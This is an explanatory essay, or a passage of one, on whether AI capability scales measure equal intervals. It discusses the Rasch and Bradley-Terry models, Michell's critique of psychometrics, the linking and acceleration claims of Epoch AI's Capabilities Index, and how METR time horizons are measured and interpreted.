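On the median task, the top tier leads the middle tier by 16 percentage points, and the middle tier leads the bottom tier by 19. On the harder task, the first gap is the larger one, at 14 points against 8.5. In log odds, the gaps are equal, at about 0.77 on both tasks, but this result depends on the Rasch formula. Because every agent attempted every task equally often, the testers could have ranked the agents by counting successes, but they needed the formula to measure how far apart the agents were.

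Ratings of chess players have the same form, with an opponent in place of an item. In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B, ignoring draws, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S_A and S_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a 64 percent chance of winning against any opponent, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. One unit of θ equals about 174 Elo points. The Bradley-Terry model, which *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) describes as a common way to rank language models, uses the Rasch formula for the chance that people or an AI judge will prefer one model's answer to another's:

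P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Rating systems that measure differences in log odds make predictions that can fail. Suppose A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1. Log odds add, so the odds multiply, and A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86 percent of the time. If A wins only 70 percent of the time, no set of ratings will fit all three results. Ratings also can't fit a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

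The shape of the curve is also partly an empirical matter. Elo ratings originally assumed that performances follow a bell curve. According to Lewis, weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted, so chess organizations switched to the logistic curve, which allows for more upsets. The choice affects the sizes of gaps near the ends of the scale. For models that get 90, 95 and 99 percent of steps right, the gain from 95 to 99 is 2.2 times the gain from 90 to 95 on the logistic curve and 1.9 times on the bell curve. The three tiers of security agents are all near the middle, so the two gaps between them are almost equal on either curve. Testers would need a lot of data on very easy and very hard items to choose between the curves.

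### When items have different slopes

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Test designers often find that this is false and add a slope, or discrimination, aⱼ for each item j. The log odds become aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), and the gap between models A and B becomes

aⱼ(θ_A − θ_B)

which changes from item to item. If A is 1 unit more able than B, its lead in log odds is 0.5 on an item with a slope of 0.5 and 2 on an item with a slope of 2.

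Different slopes also mean that the items no longer have a fixed order. If two items have difficulty 0 and those two slopes, a model with ability −1 succeeds 38 percent of the time on the flatter item and 12 percent on the steeper one. A model with ability +1 succeeds 62 percent of the time on the flatter item and 88 percent on the steeper one. The steeper item is harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, so the table fails the first condition for additive measurement, which comes before double cancellation.

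For three models A, B and C, the ratio (θ_A − θ_B)/(θ_B − θ_C) is still the same on every item, because the slope cancels when we divide one gap by the other. But this ratio depends on assuming that the curves are logistic, and we can no longer use the simple check for additivity that relies on order alone.

Testers also have trouble estimating the slopes, because they usually have many items and few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treated safe responses to harmful prompts as correct answers. Across repeated random splits of the data, the 25 items with the steepest estimated slopes kept only 28 percent of that steepness on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. Adding assumptions that pulled extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. Slopes that depend so much on the sample, or on the added assumptions, are a weak basis for judging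 how far apart two models are.

Robert Mokken's scale requires only that the chance of success on each item never falls as ability rises. It doesn't assume a particular curve, so one item's curve can be nearly flat and then steep while another's is the reverse. We can then replace every ability θ with θ³ and adjust all the curves to match, and the predicted answers will be exactly the same, so the scale fixes only the order of the models.

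This helps explain two statements that seem to conflict. *BRIDGE* (2026) holds that item response theory fixes abilities except for the choice of zero and unit. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites psychometricians who think that any transformation that preserves the order of abilities gives an equally valid model. The first is right if the curve must stay logistic, and the second is right if we may change the curve's shape along with the scale. We can test whether a logistic curve fits the data, but a good fit doesn't require us to use the scale that makes the curve logistic.

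### Sums or products

Even a perfectly additive table leaves one choice open. If success depends on the sum of ability and easiness, it also depends on the product of their exponentials, because

e^(θ + x) = e^θ × e^x

Both descriptions rank every combination of model and item in the same order and predict the same success rates. Luce and Narens (1983) call the additive form "equally satisfactory" in classical physics, although physicists usually prefer the product. For example, they write mass as volume times density, but could equally write log mass as log volume plus log density.

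The choice of scale affects any claim about the pace of progress. Suppose three models released a year apart have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the additive scale, so that progress is steady. On the exponential scale their abilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second year's gain is almost three times the first year's. Dalton's temperature scale differed from the ordinary one in the same way, because he treated equal ratios of pressure as equal steps. Experiments can establish that each year's gain offset the same increase in difficulty, but not whether to describe that gain as adding a unit or multiplying by 2.7.

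The exponential has a natural interpretation when the results are wins and losses. If w = e^θ is a player's Bradley-Terry strength, player 1's odds of beating player 2 are w₁/w₂. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent, and a strength of zero would mean always losing. Lewis accepts this as a true ratio scale of winning odds, but warns against reading it as a scale of skill. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and another gets 4, their odds of answering a question correctly are in the ratio 9 to 4, but few people would call the first student 2.25 times as good at math.

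Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, do treat the exponential as a ratio scale of ability. They profiled six AI systems on eight capabilities, such as language and social cognition. Language models rated how much of each capability every test item demanded, from level 0 to level 5. The researchers then estimated each system's log-capability c and reported θ = e^c. For an item at level D, the system's margin on that capability is

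c − λD

where λ sets how much harder each level is than the last. They fixed λ at 1, so each level is e ≈ 2.7 times as difficult as the one below.

A single system's results can't determine the overall slope separately from the scale of capabilities and demands. Suppose we double λ and all the log-capabilities, and halve the effect of the margin on success. With the rest of the model adjusted to match, it predicts the same answers, but every θ is squared. A system that was twice as capable as another is now four times as capable. So "twice as capable" depends on fixing λ at 1, and the scale is a ratio scale only after that choice is made.

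Prunty and colleagues then combined the capabilities into a score for how well a system suits a task, weighting them by what 410 employees said their work required. With an ordinary average, the ranking of systems could have depended on the choice of exponent. Suppose one system has capabilities of 10 and 10 and another has 4 and 15, with equal weights. The first has the higher average (10 against 9.5), but if we square all the capabilities, the second does (120.5 against 100). By default, the researchers used the geometric mean, which multiplies the capabilities instead of adding them. The first system then leads both before squaring (10 against 7.7) and after (100 against 60). The choice of exponent therefore changes the ratios between scores but not the ranking of systems for a task.

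*UtilityBench* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to judgments about which errors are worse, then exponentiates the results to get penalties from 0.07 to 104.7. The worst error therefore counts roughly 1,500 times as much as the mildest. Taking the square root of every penalty would keep the errors in the same order but reduce that ratio to about 38. This choice could change how models rank when their total scores depend on how many mild errors outweigh one serious error. It would be better to ask people directly how many mild errors are as bad as a serious one.

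### Is ability a quantity at all?

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, writes in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (2008) that the whole field assumes mental attributes, such as abilities, are quantities, but has no research program to test this. He first made the charge in 2000. He called the field pathological because its members had accepted a hypothesis without seriously testing it, and had then ignored that they hadn't tested it.

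*Thorndike's Credo* traces the assumption to a 1918 remark by the psychologist Edward Thorndike: "All that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured". Michell thinks this led psychologists into the fallacy that whatever can be ordered must also come in amounts. The changed table above, with 65 in place of 58, is a counterexample. Its three models have a clear order, but their abilities and the easiness of the items can't be treated as amounts that add together.

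Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied that Michell's argument applies to the older practice of treating raw test scores as measurements, and is largely irrelevant to item response theory. They argued that psychologists brought probability into these models to handle measurement error, and had not stopped thinking critically. Michell answered that he was accusing psychologists, not their models. He added that psychologists could use conjoint measurement to identify predictions that hold only if an attribute is a quantity.

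Both sides seem partly right. An additive model makes predictions that data can refute, so it is more than an assumption. But software that fits the model will produce an ability estimate for every test-taker whether or not those predictions hold. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) argues that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically amount to conjoint measurement but could in principle. Likewise in AI, Michell's objection applies to testers who only fit a model and read off the gaps, but has much less force against those who also check the conditions.

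The checks need to be demanding, because a table can pass double cancellation everywhere and still not be additive. Larger tables must also satisfy further cancellation conditions. According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, Michell wants statistical tests that can tell a truly additive table from one that is merely ordered, and says that nobody has yet produced a data set that passes.

### The puzzle of the perfect item

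Michell also objects that if a test's items discriminated perfectly, the test would show which model is better but not by how much. On such a test, a model always solves items below its ability level and always fails items above it. If one model solves the ten easiest items and another solves only the nine easiest, we know that the first is better, but we can't tell whether the tenth item is slightly or vastly harder than the ninth. The success rates are all 0 or 100 percent, so there are no finite log odds to compare.

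We can see this in the formula by dividing by an amount of noise s:

log odds = (θ − b)/s

As the noise s shrinks toward zero, the chance of success jumps more abruptly from 0 to 1. Once the noise is gone, we no longer have an interval scale, only an order. It seems odd that we should learn less about a quantity from a better instrument, which suggests that the intervals came from the noise. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014), Michell insists, against the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma, that this paradox is genuine.

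Lewis suggests that an item with a sharp threshold may not be a better instrument. We can use it only to find out whether a model is above or below one point, while with a gradual curve we can also estimate roughly how far. As Lewis admits, this reply works only if the variation in a model's answers is related to its ability. If the variation comes from an unreliable answer key or a faulty connection, the estimated distances won't reflect differences in ability.

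Lewis gives an example of how noise can affect a gap. Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect a difference of 1 percent will nearly always hire Alice, while an employer who can detect only differences of 50 percent will choose her slightly more than half the time. Alice's lead in log odds is much larger with the first employer than with the second, although neither she nor Bob has changed.

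Testers can change some of the noise in an AI model's results, because most models have a setting for how randomly they choose words. At the lowest setting, a model will usually give the same answer every time, so its success rate on any one item is close to 0 or 100 percent. A tester could run several models at a range of settings and compare the gaps between them. If all the gaps grew or shrank in the same proportion, the noise would have changed only the unit of measurement, and a claim that one gap was twice another would still hold. If the proportions changed too, the tester would have learned something about how the models choose words, but would need another way to measure how much better one model is than another.

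## A single scale built from many benchmarks

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to stop being useful within one to three years. Most models fail nearly every item at first, but the best models soon pass nearly all of them. No single benchmark can therefore show how much models have improved since GPT-4. Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index to measure that improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks and calculates their relative difficulty from the results of models tested on more than one.

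### From scores to points

The index uses the item response formula with a slope, but a whole benchmark takes the place of an item. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

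Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The computer used only these scores to place models on the scale, with no information about release dates or computing power.

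The slope determines how much a point on the index is worth on a given benchmark. WeirdML, a programming benchmark, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Since the odds of success are e^(α(C − D)), a gain of 5 points multiplies them by e^(5α). That is e^0.40 ≈ 1.5 on WeirdML and e^1.05 ≈ 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI gives these expected scores:

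| Index score | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model whose index score rises from 145 to 150 should gain 10 percentage points on one benchmark and 24 on the other, and both gains count as the same improvement on the index.

Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The Bayesian model starts with very broad ranges of plausible values for capability and difficulty, then narrows them to fit the benchmark scores. The published score is the average of the narrowed range, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the top and bottom 5 percent. An AI model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify.

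The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If scores typically miss their expected value by σ when that value is 50 percent, then at an expected score of μ they miss by

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

When σ is 10 percentage points, a score typically misses its expected value by 6 points if that value is 90 percent and by 2 points if it is 99 percent. A surprising score on a noisy benchmark therefore changes a model's position on the scale less than an equally surprising score on a reliable one.

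Scores alone can't fix the zero or the unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead puts those two models at 130 and 150:

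index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

OpenAI's o1 scores 2.28 in the paper, which would convert to about 141 (130 + 20 × 0.47/0.84). Epoch AI fixes the scores of the two anchor models, so they have no uncertainty. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

### Four choices

Some of the decisions behind the index matter much more than others:

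| Choice | What Epoch AI does | What a different choice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Sets two models at 130 and 150 | Only the numbers |
| Link function | Uses the logistic curve | Sizes of gaps |
| Shared curve shape | Gives every benchmark the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope | Sizes of gaps, including whether progress has sped up |
| Benchmark selection | Prefers diverse, economically valuable, widely used benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered | Sizes of gaps and the order of models |

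Even the weak form of the thesis about AI allows for the choice of units. The moderate form is about choices like the link function and the shared shape, and the strong form depends on choices like benchmark selection.

Selecting benchmarks includes deciding how to group questions into them, which affects how much those questions count. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much in the fit, although no model had answered a new question. Their method uses each benchmark's overall score because results on individual questions are often unavailable.

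New data can also change the relative sizes of gaps. In an early fit to 39 benchmarks, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3 at about 144, almost 6 points behind GPT-5. By September 2026, o3's score had risen to 147, 3 points behind. GPT-5 was at 150 both times, so o3's distance from it fell from 29 percent of the gap between the two anchors to 15 percent. A change of units can't explain this drop, because it would not have affected the percentage.

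### Is a point worth the same everywhere?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that equal gains in points are equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. It adds that a change in the slope of the trend does mean faster or slower progress.

Epoch AI relies on that claim when it compares gaps. It reports that since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That comparison is valid only if the scale has equal intervals. Epoch AI also puts the lag at four months. Stretching part of the scale wouldn't change that figure, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached the level an open model has reached now.

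Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the intervals come from the assumed curve and not from the models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the steps from 27 to 50 percent, from 50 to 73 and from 73 to 88 are equal gains in capability under the logistic curve. If we instead use a clipped line, where the score rises in proportion to capability until it levels off at 100 percent, the same steps are worth 23, 23 and 15, so the last is about two-thirds as large as the others.

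The two curves fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues found that the logistic curve accounted for 86.4 percent of the variation in scores and the clipped line for 86.8 percent. Two other standard criteria slightly favored the logistic curve. The curves differ most near 0 and 100 percent, where AI scores are noisy and are weak evidence of capability.

Lewis nonetheless considers the choice between such curves a relatively minor problem. A model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another, so changing the curve shifts individual models' positions on the scale but has little effect on the overall pattern. As evidence, Lewis reports a correlation of about 0.97 between index scores and the models' ranks.

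That correlation can't show that the gaps between scores are right, because scales that put models in the same order tend to correlate strongly even when their gaps differ. Ranks would also be a poor measure of the pace of progress. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, its best model would climb a hundred places instead of one, even though it would be no more capable.

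Because Epoch AI uses the word "impressive", its index can be compared with people's impressions, and the two don't match well. In a version of the fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Many people had felt that the first jump was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, and that scores for the older models are unreliable because there are so few of them. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals never measured impressiveness. Impressions are too vague to decide between these explanations, but they don't support the claim of linearity either.

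Lewis's more serious objection is that the formula gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, letting only difficulty and slope differ. Lewis sees no good reason for this, and observes that real benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve to varying degrees. Without the assumption of a shared shape, the index would determine only the order of the models, as Mokken's scale does.

This matters because people design new benchmarks to separate the newest models. Lewis describes how this could hide a slowdown. Suppose models are improving more and more slowly, but each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last and covers a narrower range of ability. Scores would keep rising as fast as before. The formula can in principle detect this, because a narrower benchmark has a steeper slope, but only if the curves all have the same shape.

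### Joining old tests to new ones

Schools face a similar problem when they measure how much children learn over several years. A ten-year-old and a fifteen-year-old can't usefully sit the same exam, so testers join exams for different ages into one scale, a practice called *vertical scaling*. Lewis considers it the closest human equivalent of the index and calls it "nightmarish". Some methods compress the gaps between older children and others stretch them, so the same children's progress can seem to be speeding up or stalling, and there is little evidence to show which is right.

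Suppose old models have taken only an old benchmark and new models only a new one. Adding 10 to the capability of every new model and to the difficulty of the new benchmark would not change any predicted score, so the distance between the two generations on the index would be arbitrary.

If only one model has taken both benchmarks, its results fix the benchmarks' relative position but not the relative size of their units. Suppose this model has capability C₀. If we move every new model's capability and the new benchmark's difficulty halfway toward C₀, and double the new benchmark's slope, the predictions stay the same even though the new models are now half as far apart. To fix the unit, we need at least two models of different ability that have taken both benchmarks.

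For example, two linking models, P and Q, have taken both an old benchmark and a new one. On the old benchmark, which has a slope of 1, P scores 73 percent and Q scores 88 percent, so Q is 1 unit ahead. On the new benchmark, P scores 12 percent and Q scores 50 percent, a gap of 2 in log odds, so the new benchmark has a slope of 2. A third model, R, has taken only the new benchmark and scores 88 percent. Its log odds are 2 higher than Q's, and dividing by the slope puts R 1 unit ahead of Q.

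If Q had scored 84 percent on the old benchmark instead of 88, the gap between P and Q would shrink to 0.66 units, the slope of the new benchmark would rise to 3, and R's lead over Q would also shrink to 0.66. An error of 4 percentage points in one linking score would therefore shorten every distance measured only on the new benchmark by a third. A third benchmark joined to the second in the same way would have the same error.

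A good link therefore needs several models that differ in ability and score well away from 0 and 100 percent on both benchmarks. New benchmarks often lack such models. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all available scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. Epoch AI's rule that a model needs four scores between 10 and 90 percent helps, but it doesn't ensure that those four benchmarks link one generation of tests to the next.

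AI testers have an advantage over schools because they can give a new benchmark to a model from three years ago, if it is still available, while a school can't give a new test to a fifteen-year-old as they were at ten. When testers release a benchmark, they could deliberately choose linking models instead of relying on whatever overlap happens to exist.

The same applies when someone revises a benchmark. The safest approach is to treat the revised version as a new benchmark with its own difficulty and slope, and to run several models on both. If L is a model's log odds on the old version and L′ its log odds on the new one, the formula predicts that

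L′ = (α′/α)L + α′(D − D′)

where α′ and D′ are the slope and difficulty of the new version. If we plot L′ against L, the models should lie along a straight line. A revision that makes every question somewhat harder moves the line, and one that separates models more sharply tilts it, but in both cases the two versions can share a scale. If the points follow a bend, the two versions don't have the same curve shape. If they scatter by more than the variation between repeated runs, the revision has changed which models do well, and the versions are probably measuring different abilities.

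A revision can be sound even if the plot is scattered. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model that could no longer copy solutions from GitHub would fall below a line drawn through models that had never copied them, so its old score should not be used to link the two versions.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Measuring whether AI progress has sped up requires a scale with equal intervals and good links between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for a single change in the growth rate of top scores and found one in April 2024. The top capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. On the published scale, Epoch AI estimates that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its estimate uses data from December 2021 onwards, though it advises caution about scores from before 2023.

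The method that found this bend can also produce false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average. Those tests counted only a doubling of speed as an acceleration, and the speedup in the real data falls just short of doubling. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

In a more demanding test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to early data on four measures and checked how well each trend predicted the later data. The measures were the index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a separate index of math problems, and WeirdML. On the first three, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves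 did almost as well. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

The obvious explanation is that reasoning models sped up progress, but Lewis offers another, which is that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, most of them in math, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strong. The slopes of these new benchmarks average about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without regularization, a fitting penalty that pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary values.

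The formula adjusts for slope, so steeper slopes don't create an acceleration by themselves. A rise of 2 in log odds counts as 25 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 but only 9.5 points on one with a slope of 0.21. Errors in the estimated slopes, however, can distort the trend. If newer benchmarks were really twice as steep as older ones but the fit made them only 1.5 times as steep, gains on the newer benchmarks would look a third too large, which is enough to turn a speed-up of 1.5 times into one of 2. It isn't clear that the ratio of 2 is closer to the truth, since estimates without the penalty are also more vulnerable to noise.

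The rates also depend on the shape that the benchmarks' curves are assumed to share. We could make the rates for non-reasoning and reasoning models, 6 and 14 points a year, equal by counting each point in the lower part of the scale as 2.3 points in the upper part. No set of scores could refute this if we also bent the benchmarks' curves to match. But every curve that crossed the boundary would have to bend at the same level of capability, which might correspond to a score of 30 percent on one benchmark and 70 percent on another. If ordinary logistic curves fit the scores equally well, these bends are a needless complication.

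There is more evidence on whether new benchmarks tilted the index toward reasoning models. WeirdML fits Lewis's account, because it is a single benchmark with a low slope and shows no acceleration. In the math index, the only component from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40 percent lower than the others. But Epoch AI attributes the WeirdML result to the test's limits. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

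Lewis calls the case for a tilted index far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become steeper while the formula corrected for it properly. Older benchmarks may also look shallow because most models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling on them, which makes the slopes of those benchmarks hard to estimate.

The scores of non-reasoning models complicate both accounts. In Epoch AI's September data, the top score among them rose from 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 130 in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), or about 3 points a year, and then to 137.6 by February 2025 (GPT-4.5), or about 11 points a year. If reasoning alone explained the acceleration, these models' scores should not have risen faster too. A stretch in the scale above 130 would explain the change, but so would better training methods that helped both kinds of model. The rates are very uncertain, since GPT-4's 90 percent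 interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 ranks above GPT-4.5 however the scale is stretched. o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. GPT-4.5, released two months later, scored 137.6, with an interval from 134.9 to 139.4. A different selection of benchmarks might put GPT-4.5 ahead, so this is good evidence that reasoning models moved ahead on the kind of work these benchmarks contain.

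Ho and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which benchmarks they included. They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the overall pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 percent of the fits. But random removal leaves much the same mixture of old and new benchmarks, so it can't reveal a bias that the new ones share. The researchers also found that models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on others. That difference equals two to three months of progress and could be due to chance.

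A reader of Lewis's essay proposed three more direct tests. Epoch AI could refit the index with other common link functions and see whether the acceleration remains. It could score each model using only benchmarks that existed before the model did, so that nobody could have designed them around it. Or it could let a benchmark's slope differ between models that came before it and models that came after. Lewis expects the acceleration to remain under a different link function and to shrink only slightly if older benchmarks get more weight, but would not treat either result as proof that the acceleration was real. If it disappeared under a reasonable alternative, that would be strong evidence against it. Using only older benchmarks would leave less data, though, so that test might miss a real acceleration.

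Even a real acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and math, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also suggests that an acceleration would be easier to interpret if a point on the index corresponded to something outside the tests, such as an amount of revenue.

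## Measuring capability in hours and money

Epoch AI could choose any numbers for the two reference models that set its scale. Testers don't choose the units when they measure in hours or dollars. Both measures have a true zero and equal units, and people cared about them long before AI existed. If we could express capability in one of them, we might not have to stipulate a scale.

### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

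To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times people on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers usually set a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful ones. A task that one person completed in 1 hour and another in 4 hours therefore counts as a 2-hour task. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time.

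Each model attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted this curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The log odds of success are β(log h − log t), which is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because the difficulty is based on measured human time, a model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

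OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. If a model has a 50 percent horizon of 110 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 22 minutes, β is about 0.86. The curve then predicts a success rate of 65 percent on 55-minute tasks and 22 percent on eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

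GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had since doubled about every 207 days. *METR Time Horizons* puts more recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explaining that the best models had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

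The choice of tasks also limits what a horizon means. All the tasks are scored by a program, single mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and no other agents are involved. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource or a changing environment. The average success rate fell by about 8 percentage points with each additional kind, though models improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. When METR (2026) revised the set, which now has 228 tasks, it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

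In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If a model never succeeds at a kind of work, its results don't show a task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time.

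### Twice the hours

Lizka Vaintrob, who warned against reading units into FrontierMath scores, is more comfortable with time horizons. Vaintrob counts them among "natural" metrics, which directly estimate a real-world quantity. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly argues that human time provides a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, whether measured in hours, minutes or seconds.

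Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, asks what happens if we treat task length as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability rises in proportion to the time horizon, Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes of capability, more than all earlier progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5.

The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon weakens this example. At the lower end of Cotra's interval, the gain would have been only about 25 minutes. But Lewis gives other examples, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Later steps are larger in any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds an amount equal to the current total.

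A defender of hours could reply that this isn't absurd. Someone whose savings more than double in a month has gained more in that month than in their whole life before, and money is still a suitable measure of savings. The reply works for hours as a measure of task length, but it doesn't show that capability resembles savings, and we don't usually talk about ability that way. A mathematician can solve problems that would take a child thousands of times as long as the times tables do, but few people would call the mathematician thousands of times as capable as the child.

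On a logarithmic scale, the same release looks like a much smaller advance. Going from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Lewis also found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a score about 6 percentage points higher on METR's tasks. Doublings also kept pace with points on Epoch AI's index until METR's tasks became too easy, so an exponential rise in hours and a steady rise in points can describe the same progress.

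Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how people work. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, then steady gains in a model's ability will produce exponential growth in its horizon. For example, someone who tries one combination a second needs up to 1,000 seconds to open a lock with three dials and up to 10,000 seconds to open one with four, so adding one dial multiplies the time by ten. Psychologists have also found that the times people take on tests are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and that differences in ability tend to multiply those times.

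None of this proves that the logarithm is the true scale of capability, because the measured times would be the same whether we counted the lock's dials or its combinations.

Short tasks also don't add up to a long task, even though their hours do. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up. An eight-hour task has to be a connected piece of work, like debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't represent eight times the ability of a one-hour horizon.

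### When equal multiples are not equal steps

We might use hours more cautiously and treat each doubling as an equal step in capability, which is a testable claim. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, rather than assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time.

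The curve was close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch may be partly due to the time people spent reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. In a small sample of recordings, Kwa and colleagues saw this take up between a quarter and three-quarters of people's time on 5-to-15-minute tasks.

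Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability on the tasks. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be better estimates of ability than of the length of task a model can complete. They also see no reason to expect the line to stay straight for tasks longer than METR's.

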